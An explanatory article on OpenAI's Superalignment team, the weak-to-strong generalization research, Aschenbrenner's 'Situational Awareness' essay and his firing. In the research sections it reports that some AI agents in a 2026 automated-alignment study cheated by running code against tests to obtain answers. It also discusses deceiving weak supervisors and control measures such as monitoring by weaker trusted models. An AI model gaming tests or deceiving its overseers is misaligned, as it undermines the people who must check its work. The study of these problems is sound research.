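# Ilya Sutskever and Leopold Aschenbrenner: the Superalignment team and the dedication of "Situational Awareness"

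## The Superalignment team and the research the two men published together

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until May 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024, and later started an investment fund. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a long essay series on how soon AI might overtake people and what governments should do about it, and dedicated it to Sutskever. Whether the series shows what Sutskever and the people around him believe depends partly on how closely the two men worked together. The best record of that is the history of OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team.

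Aschenbrenner came to the team from economics. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released the same day as the essay, Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as a German who had graduated as valedictorian of Columbia University at 19. He then did economics research at Oxford and elsewhere, and joined the Future Fund, a four-person foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried. He joined OpenAI after the fund collapsed in November 2022 along with FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

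The main events fall within twelve months:

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board removes the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever's vote. Altman returns within days.
- 14 December 2023: the team publishes its first paper, and OpenAI opens a $10 million grants program for outside researchers.
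- April 2024: OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner.
- Mid-May 2024: Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI dissolves the team.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness", and Sutskever co-founds a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

### Why OpenAI created the team

In 2023 the main way to make a language model behave as its developers wanted was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several answers from the model. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores to train the first. This method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, no rater can reliably tell whether it is safe to run, and training on the rater's judgments may reward code that only looks safe.

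Leike and Sutskever gave this as the reason for the new team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, "could arrive this decade". They focused on superintelligence rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, because they did not know how fast the technology would move and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

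The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research (the study of how to make AI follow human intent) roughly as well as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to work out how to align more capable systems. To trust the first automated researcher, the team needed a training method for tasks that people cannot judge, and ways to search the finished model for bad behavior and for problems in its internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They defined success in a footnote as evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

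The two leaders signed the announcement as its authors. Below their names, OpenAI credited "Leopold Aschenbrenner and others from the Superalignment team", so Aschenbrenner was the only contributor it named. He told Patel that the team's task was to find "the successor to RLHF", and that he had wanted an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up the development of Covid vaccines. One attraction he mentioned was that "Ilya was backing it."

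### The promise of computing power

When OpenAI created the team, it promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. That figure was based on the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases did not increase it.

Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got near that share. The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. One source added that OpenAI had never told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or a percent or two at first with most of it in the final year. On the second reading, OpenAI could still have kept its promise until it disbanded the team in May 2024.

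One of Kahn's sources said that the trouble had plagued the team from the start, and five said that it worsened after the November 2023 board events. The sources also said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's share of compute. Leike made the complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

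Aschenbrenner also spoke on the record, telling Patel that the commitment "was used to recruit people" and that OpenAI had not kept it. He thought the right amount was open to reasonable debate, but objected that OpenAI had made a public promise because something would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and had then let more urgent work take priority. He had just lost his job at OpenAI and had reason to be bitter, but his account fits those of Leike and Kahn's sources. Because Kahn's sources are anonymous, it is impossible to tell how independent the accounts are. A later, second-hand figure puts the team's real share at between one and two percent. It comes from *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

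OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it addressed the promise that summer, after members of the US Senate (2024) asked whether the company would still honor it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. In a post on 1 August, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman said the 20% was going to "safety efforts across the entire company".

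Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but it is broader than the original promise. Leike and Sutskever had assigned the computing power to aligning superintelligence, and had described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. They expected many teams to contribute, so OpenAI could have kept its promise without giving the Superalignment team the full 20%. Counting all safety work toward the total is harder to reconcile with the 2023 text.

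By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn reported that after Leike resigned, the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other groups. OpenAI said it had merged the team into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the change defensible but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a joint post, thanking him and calling for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a turn toward testing models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling much stronger ones.

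### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, was an attempt to study the weakness of RLHF before it became a practical problem. No one in 2023 had a superhuman model to supervise, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superintelligence. They reasoned that a large model already knows a good deal from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. It might therefore not need a teacher that knows more than it does, and the small model's flawed labels might be enough to show it which of its abilities to use.

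For each task the researchers did three things:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label a fresh set of examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with good supervision. They called this score the strong ceiling.

To compare the three scores they defined a measure, performance gap recovered (PGR):

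PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

In an invented example, the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large model gets 80% after training on correct labels but 72% after training on the small model's labels. The large model has recovered 12 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, so PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it did with correct labels.

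The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, including sentiment, ethics and commonsense reasoning, the large models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, large models recovered over 40% when the teacher was not much smaller, but almost nothing when it was tiny. Training in stages helped on the puzzles, with the small model teaching a medium one, which then taught a larger one.

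The third task was reward modelling, the step in RLHF where a model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Of the three tasks, it was the closest to real alignment work and had the worst results. The large models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

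Their most striking improvement came from a small change to the training objective. Training normally penalizes the large model for departing from the teacher's label, which encourages it to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found signs of this. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the large model fitted the errors. They added a term that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term slightly hurt smaller students, and OpenAI acknowledged in its summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

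The authors called their methods proofs of concept and said the experiment was probably too easy, partly because pretraining text is full of human answers to the kinds of questions they used. The large models had in effect already seen good performance, whereas pretraining text might contain no such examples of a superhuman model's most important knowledge. The authors partly answered this concern with a computer vision experiment in which a student model pretrained without classification labels still recovered about half the gap.

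The researchers also worried about imitation. Future models will be very good at predicting what people will say, and might learn to tell human supervisors what those supervisors already believe. The large models in the experiment had no special skill at predicting small models. To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran a test, reported in an appendix, in which they wrote the small model's answer into every question so that it was easy to copy. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with it. This is one of the paper's strongest pieces of evidence against optimism.

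### What later research has found

The models in the 2023 experiment are now several generations old, but researchers are still studying a question that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* left open, which is why a student model can outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes much of the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned things the other has not. A student that scores 60% alone can therefore learn from a teacher that scores 70% and reach 75%. Its experiments covered 12 pairs of openly available models. If this explanation is right, the method will help less as models become more similar.

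Theorists have studied the limits of training on flawed labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It also warns against training the student too long on weak labels, in line with the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, training on weak labels leads to biased answers even if the labels are cleaned up first. A procedure that converges on the right answer exists in theory, but the field still needs one that is practical for real language models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide when it needs the weak label. This requires trusting the strong model's judgment of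 its own knowledge, and the paper acknowledges that the method could fail if strong models learn to deceive weak supervisors.

The largest jump in scores came in April 2026 from a group at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The group included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both co-written the 2023 paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, a task much like the one that had gone worst in 2023. The two people reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing results, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. This system is a modest version of the automated alignment researcher that Leike and Sutskever had set as their goal in 2023.

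This work did not settle the original problem. The best method carried over well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well to coding, with 0.47, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When the group tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Some of the agents also cheated, for instance by running code against tests to get answers they were supposed to predict, and the researchers disqualified those entries. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions and receive PGR scores, which can't be computed without the correct answers. People overseeing a superhuman model would have no such scores. By August 2026 Anthropic had moved its automated researchers on to public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy.

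### Twelve names on one paper

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has twelve authors, including Sutskever and Aschenbrenner. Asterisks mark everyone except Sutskever and Leike, who headed the team, as primary authors. In its post about the paper, OpenAI listed Aschenbrenner among eight authors and Sutskever in a longer list of contributors. This looks like the usual division between a leader who sets a direction and the people who run the experiments, though neither list records who did what. Aschenbrenner also helped set up the team's $10 million grant program. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his website, For Our Posterity, he wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen".

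They had little time together on the team. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving 2023, less than five months after the team was publicly announced and three weeks before the paper came out.

The two men belonged to the same small team and worked on the same technical problem, on which Aschenbrenner was a principal researcher. The paper doesn't show how often they talked. It also doesn't discuss government control of AI or rivalry with China, so it isn't evidence of what Sutskever thought about either. It links him just as closely to Yining Chen and Manas Joglekar, who were primary authors, and nobody looks to them for evidence of his opinions.

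Even on technical questions, the paper is an uncertain guide to what Sutskever himself thought. An appendix lists assumptions behind the plan, including that pretrained models will not have long-term goals of their own and that moderately superhuman models will be around long enough to help align stronger ones. The appendix does not treat these assumptions as valid by default. The paper has twelve authors, and there is no telling which of them believed what. The July 2023 announcement is better evidence because Sutskever was one of only two authors. In it, he said publicly that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that a concerted effort could solve the alignment problem in four years.

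## The dedication, and where the essay agrees and disagrees with Sutskever

The second page of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) reads "Dedicated to Ilya Sutskever." Aschenbrenner gives no reason for the dedication. In a disclaimer below it, he writes that although he used to work at OpenAI, he drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". He then thanks nine people by name for "formative discussions", including Sutskever, Leike, Patel and Collin Burns, the weak-to-strong paper's lead author. He also thanks friends for comments on earlier drafts but doesn't name them, so there is no sign that Sutskever read the essay before publication.

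Sutskever's name appears again under the epigraph that opens the first chapter, "The models, they just want to learn." Aschenbrenner dates the remark to about 2015 and credits it to Sutskever "via Dario Amodei", the chief executive of Anthropic and a former colleague of Sutskever's at OpenAI. The quotation therefore relies on Amodei's memory of something Sutskever said about nine years earlier. On the next page Aschenbrenner repeats the line and adds his own extension, "you scale them up, and they learn more".

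Aschenbrenner last updated the PDF on 6 June 2024, about three weeks after Sutskever left OpenAI and 13 days before Sutskever announced his new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Lee (2024) noted that month, in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's “situational awareness”*, that the departures of Sutskever and Leike had revived interest in Aschenbrenner's firing. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Sutskever still worked at OpenAI, so Aschenbrenner was not flattering a boss. This is a guess, but he may have meant the dedication as a tribute to the leader of a team that OpenAI had just dissolved.

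Sutskever is not known to have commented publicly on the essay or its dedication. Patel interviewed him for an hour and a half in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*), and neither man mentioned Aschenbrenner. Sutskever did say that essays predicting what AI will do are interesting to read, but that seeing an AI do those things is "incomparable".

The dedication shows that Aschenbrenner admired Sutskever, but not whether Sutskever agreed with any of the essay, since an author can dedicate a work to anyone without asking. The acknowledgment is better evidence of influence because it records that the two men talked and that Aschenbrenner thought the conversations had shaped him, though it doesn't record what they discussed.

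The introduction gives readers some reason to think the essay presents a group's view. Aschenbrenner writes that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understand what is coming, and he offers to explain "what we see". Later he separates himself from this group, complaining that people in San Francisco who talk about AGI too often ignore national security. He told friends there that the government would end up running the development of superintelligence. He writes that most of them "simply haven't considered the possibility", but that most agreed once they had. By his own account, he brought his best-known political claim to his friends rather than learning it from them.

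### The argument of the essay

Aschenbrenner argues in seven steps:

1. The computing power that companies use to train the best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of three. Better algorithms add about as much again. He calls the combined quantity effective compute, and expects it to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4.
2. Developers also remove obvious handicaps, for example by giving models tools and turning chatbots into agents. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that the two trends together will produce an automated AI researcher by 2027.
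3. Companies then run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of such researchers, which make a decade's progress in algorithms in about a year.
4. The result is superintelligence by the end of the decade, with a military value comparable to that of nuclear weapons.
5. China and other states will try to steal the technology, and the laboratories cannot stop them.
6. Nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and so fast a transition leaves little time to learn.
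7. The US government therefore takes charge in some form by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he calls "The Project".

At the rates in the first step, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in four years, so the figure of 100,000 assumes somewhat faster growth. Much of the urgency in the last three steps comes from the third. Aschenbrenner grants that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly.

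### Scaling and the date of superintelligence

Sutskever and Aschenbrenner once gave similar dates for superintelligence. Sutskever and Leike wrote in July 2023 that it could arrive within the decade, and Aschenbrenner wrote a year later that it would. By November 2025 Sutskever was more cautious, telling Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or between about 2030 and 2045. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, by contrast, Aschenbrenner forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, about two years earlier than in the essay, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

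Much of this gap comes from a disagreement about scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more data and computing power. Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

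His reason was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said today's models resemble the first. He thought people must learn by some better principle, since they become reliable even at mathematics and coding, which evolution cannot have prepared them for.

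Some readers evidently took this to mean that progress was about to stop. Sutskever then clarified on X that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. In July 2026, after SSI made a deal for a large supply of Nvidia chips, he said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

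Aschenbrenner also thought scale alone would not be enough. He warned that labs would run out of internet text and that enlarging current models would then stop working. But he expected the labs to find a way past this "data wall" soon, perhaps through synthetic data or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A year and a half later, companies were spending heavily on reinforcement learning, and Sutskever still thought nobody knew how to build the real thing.

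The two also differ over automated research. When Patel raised the idea of a million copies of Sutskever working on a server, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. He complained that the whole industry had fixed on self-improving AI when there was something better to build. In 2023, though, he had put his name to the Superalignment team's plan for an automated researcher. None of these later remarks shows what he believed when the essay appeared in June 2024. His published views on the pace of AI were then close to Aschenbrenner's.

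### Security at the laboratories

Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to theft by foreign governments, which he had already written a memo about at OpenAI in 2023. He wants companies to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. He thinks the theft of GPT-4 would do little harm. He mainly fears that China will steal the first model able to do AI research and use it to start its own rapid push toward superintelligence. The United States would then lose its lead and any time it had to make the technology safe. Because defenses against a capable state take years to build, he wants the work to start at once.

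He considered it even more urgent to protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models with the same computing power. He estimated that within a few years, having these secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' costs. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that one of them could pass on a key recipe in an hour-long call. Probably only a few dozen people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

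He proposed a remedy in two stages. Companies could quickly adopt the habits of trading firms, whose employees also know valuable secrets. Stopping a determined state would take much more, including data centers with no outside connection, security clearances, constant monitoring of researchers, and approval from several people before anyone could run code. He thought this would require the government, because a company that accepted a 10% slowdown for security would lose ground to its rivals, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it.

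Aschenbrenner takes his main precedent from the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly and, with no published result to correct them, turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this choice doomed their project.

Aschenbrenner's evidence about the AI companies is uneven. Google DeepMind had admitted that its protection of model weights was at level 0 on a scale that runs to 4. American prosecutors had charged a Google employee with stealing code, which he got past the company's defenses by pasting it into Apple Notes and saving it as PDFs. But Aschenbrenner also relies on an unnamed security expert, on rumors, and on the investor Marc Andreessen, who called it his "own assumption" that China was downloading all American AI research every night.

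Sutskever did not discuss foreign theft in the 2023 announcement or the 2025 interview. But he did withhold some technical ideas in the interview. When Patel asked how to make models learn as people do, he said that he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", which he blamed on unexplained "circumstances". Commercial rivalry would be enough to explain his reticence, so we can't infer from it whether he shares Aschenbrenner's fear of espionage.

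### Alignment

The chapter on superalignment is closest to the two men's shared work, and in it Aschenbrenner mentions his year of research "with Ilya and the Superalignment team". He writes that he is not a "doomer". He considers the technical problem solvable and thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and permanent dictatorship.

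He illustrates the problem with the example of a company that trains a powerful model, by trial and error, to run a business and make money. Lying and fraud sometimes make money, so the training may reinforce them. The company would like to add basic rules such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law", but it can't enforce them with RLHF once people no longer understand the model's work.

For models only somewhat smarter than people, he expects a mixture of partial methods to work:

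- People can often judge work that they could not have produced, and AI assistants can help them by pointing out suspicious lines in a long program.
- A model that learns honesty on questions people understand may stay honest on harder ones, which was the hope behind the weak-to-strong experiment.
- Researchers can look inside the model for signs of lying, or read the reasoning that it writes out in English.
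- They can plant faults in a model on purpose and check whether safety training removes them.

If these methods make the models trustworthy enough, companies can use millions of copies of them to work out how to align much smarter models. Aschenbrenner calls this muddling through and admits in a footnote that, given the stakes, it is "in some sense a terrible plan".

Aschenbrenner is most afraid of how quickly AI could improve. If it goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman in less than a year, the old methods will stop working just as failures change from embarrassing to catastrophic. The newest systems may also no longer reason in English, so people would lose their best way to see what the systems are planning. He wants defenses that would limit the damage if alignment fails. Companies would keep the models on isolated computers, use weaker but trusted models to watch them, leave dangerous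 biology and chemistry out of their training, and put off long-running trial-and-error training for as long as possible. He sees little sign that any laboratory would accept the sacrifices these measures require.

The core of this plan came from the Superalignment team's plan, which Sutskever had publicly backed in 2023. The four-year deadline he and Leike set was at least as optimistic as anything in the essay.

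He later gave Patel a different account, suggesting that an AI's grasp of human values and its pursuit of them are both fragile, and that both may be cases of unreliable generalization. Aschenbrenner was more optimistic about generalization and based much of his hope on it, writing that deep learning "often generalizes in benign ways". He was referring to good behavior, while Sutskever was mainly complaining about how poorly models learn. Still, if Sutskever is right that the two problems have one cause, that weakens one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for optimism. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's forecasts, argues that research on deceptive behavior in AI has weakened it as well.

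The two men also have different goals for an aligned AI. Aschenbrenner asks that it follow basic rules, and treats the choice of its values as a separate question. Sutskever proposed an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares about people alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, and Sutskever granted that this might not be the best criterion. He added that it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he wasn't sure how. He also suggested that the answer might be not to build a reinforcement learning agent "in the usual sense", a practical point on which he came close to the essay.

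Sutskever had also changed his mind about showing AI to the public. In its founding statement of June 2024, SSI planned to work in seclusion, with one goal, one product and one roadmap. It would develop safety and capability together and "scale in peace", according to the summary in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. By November 2025 Sutskever put more weight on releasing AI in stages, because he thought people could not grasp its power until they saw it. Aschenbrenner would also loosen controls in stages, but he would begin with the system locked away and wait for very high confidence in its alignment.

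### China and the role of government

Aschenbrenner compares the military value of superintelligence to the 20-to-30-year technological lead that the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War, when it destroyed Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. He argues that China can compete by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing the algorithms. He writes that the United States would have time to slow down for safety if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear the United States would win.

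The rivals Sutskever described to Patel in the 2025 interview were companies, and he didn't mention China. He expected several companies to build very powerful systems at roughly the same time and then specialize in different kinds of work. He also said it would be nice if people could restrain the most powerful systems, or if there were "some kind of agreement or something". He was more open to agreements than Aschenbrenner, but he didn't say who the parties would be, so his remark is hardly a position on a treaty with China.

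Sutskever had been more specific in May 2023, when he, Altman and Brockman published a post on OpenAI's website about governing superintelligence. They suggested that major governments could set up a project for the leading AI efforts to join, and that the world would probably need an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. So Sutskever had endorsed a government project as one possibility a year before Aschenbrenner's essay. Many governments would run that project jointly, whereas The Project in the essay is an American effort, with democratic allies, to win a race.

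Aschenbrenner presents The Project mainly as a forecast. He imagines the laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and working with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, rather than being nationalized outright. Sutskever also expects governments to respond to AI, but he did not predict that they would take control. He told Patel that as AI becomes visibly powerful, governments and the public will want to act, and competing companies will start to cooperate on safety. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds the essay's forecasts about political coalitions less convincing than those about computing and energy, and notes that looser export controls and commercial deals have gone against the security response that Aschenbrenner expected.

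Some of the essay's sharpest passages on government apply to Sutskever. Aschenbrenner calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence. He objects to control by "random nonprofit boards" as much as by chief executives, and writes that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He almost certainly means the events of November 2023 at OpenAI, when Sutskever was on the board. Two weeks after the essay came out, Sutskever announced a startup whose only product would be superintelligence. Sutskever may still have expected the government to step in later. Aschenbrenner also thought private companies would lead the work for another few years.

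## Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI's security and his firing, and OpenAI's reply

Aschenbrenner first raised his warnings about foreign theft in a complaint about OpenAI, then his employer. When the essay came out in June 2024, he told Patel that OpenAI had formally warned him for taking the complaint to its board, and that this was a major reason it later fired him. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure. Nearly all the detail comes from Aschenbrenner himself.

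### The security memo

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, and said most of them found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members.

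According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's leaders made it clear within days that they were very unhappy about this. He gathered that the board had "hassled leadership about security". Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board, and someone there told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage. He conceded that he could have been more diplomatic.

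The remark about racism comes from a single source, but a legitimate worry may have prompted it. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, as the New York Times noted that July in a story that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. A personnel department would have reason to worry about a memo that treated Chinese employees as a risk. Nobody has published the memo, so it is unclear whether it treated them that way.

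Patel raised the possible defense that Aschenbrenner had gone outside OpenAI's chain of command. He didn't find this very convincing, because the board was supposed to make sure the company kept to its mission and needed this kind of information to do so. Aschenbrenner said he had taken the memo to OpenAI's leaders first.

### The brainstorming document

OpenAI accused him of leaking a different document. A couple of months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the safety, security and preparedness measures needed on the path to AGI. He sent the document to three outside researchers for comments, a practice he called "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". He said he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to some internal slides did not work for outsiders.

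Aschenbrenner and others pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in the document. He said the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and the absence of timelines for preparedness. He answered that the Superalignment team's four-year planning horizon was already public.

That answer is fair about the dates but incomplete. Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, but Leike and Sutskever had set that deadline for solving a research problem, not for reaching AGI. The public deadline also has no bearing on the second half of the line. If that half meant that OpenAI had no timetable for getting ready, it was an unflattering detail about the company's internal planning, but it is hard to see how a rival or a foreign government could have used it.

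Press reports often merge the memo and the document. NDTV, for example, wrote that OpenAI had named the leaked document as the reason for firing him, and then quoted his remarks about the memo as if they concerned the same text. In Aschenbrenner's account they differ in almost every respect:

| | Security memo | Brainstorming document |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2023, month unknown | About September 2023 |
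| Subject | OpenAI's weak protection against foreign theft | Measures needed on the path to AGI |
| Readers | Colleagues and leaders, then a couple of board members | Three researchers outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI's response | A formal warning | An accusation of leaking, made when it fired him |

### The firing

Aschenbrenner said that a lawyer questioned him in April 2024 and that the conversation quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on how much security AGI would need and on whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the November 2023 board events, when he had declined to sign the employees' letter against the board. OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. It had searched his digital records and found the brainstorming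 document.

Aschenbrenner said leaking was OpenAI's main reason for firing him, but that the company gave others. It told him he had been unforthcoming, because at first he could not remember who had received the document. He replied that the document was more than six months old and that he had shared it openly from his work account. The company also disliked his policy discussions with outside researchers, including someone at a think tank. He had told them that AGI would become a government project, which he later predicted in the essay.

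He said OpenAI told him that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked him to clarify, he explained that this referred to the warning he had already received over the memo. His claim is therefore narrower than the headline of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* suggests. On his account, the document was the offense, and the earlier warning was why OpenAI fired him instead of warning him again. The article itself made the same distinction and called the memo a contributing factor.

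OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest. The company still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, but he would not sign the agreement that came with it. "Freedom is priceless," he told Patel. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the same month, described a similar choice in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. Kokotajlo could either promise not to criticize the company or lose shares that had already vested.

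thezvi suspected that OpenAI had chosen the date to gain leverage over Aschenbrenner. There is no direct evidence of this, and Aschenbrenner did not allege it. He thought it was "pretty rough" to attach such conditions to vested shares, but allowed that a severance agreement might be different. Because his own shares had not vested, his case was closer to severance.

OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov at the same time, also for alleged leaking. Izmailov had co-written the weak-to-strong paper and then moved to research on reasoning. The Information, which broke the news in April 2024 citing one person with knowledge of the matter, could not establish what either man had leaked. The memo would not account for Izmailov's firing unless he had an unreported part in it.

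### What OpenAI said

OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024. A month later, a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that OpenAI appreciated "the concerns Leopold raised while at OpenAI", but that "this did not lead to his separation". Bourgeois said the company shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. Cyber Daily printed the final sentence of the statement, in which Bourgeois said that these claims included "his characterisations of our security, notably this incident", and that OpenAI had "addressed and shared" the incident with its board before he joined.

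Bourgeois did not mention the formal warning, the lawyer's questions or the brainstorming document. Most people would understand the statement as a denial that the memo played any part in the firing, which contradicts what Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him. Read narrowly, though, the statement could be consistent with his account. OpenAI might say that he was dismissed for the leak and not for his security concerns, and that the warning only affected how severe the penalty was. It might also distinguish between his concerns and his decision to take them to the board.

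Some commentators sided with Aschenbrenner. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* called the memo the more likely reason for the firing, but this was an inference from the public statements. thezvi was more careful, arguing that the leak was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's statements were true and complete. He also noted that readers had heard only Aschenbrenner's side.

### Which security incident he meant

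The incident OpenAI said it had dealt with was a breach in early 2023, which the New York Times revealed in July 2024. Two people familiar with the breach told the paper that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The hacker copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023, but did not inform the FBI or the public. They thought the intruder was a private person, and they knew of no link to any foreign state.

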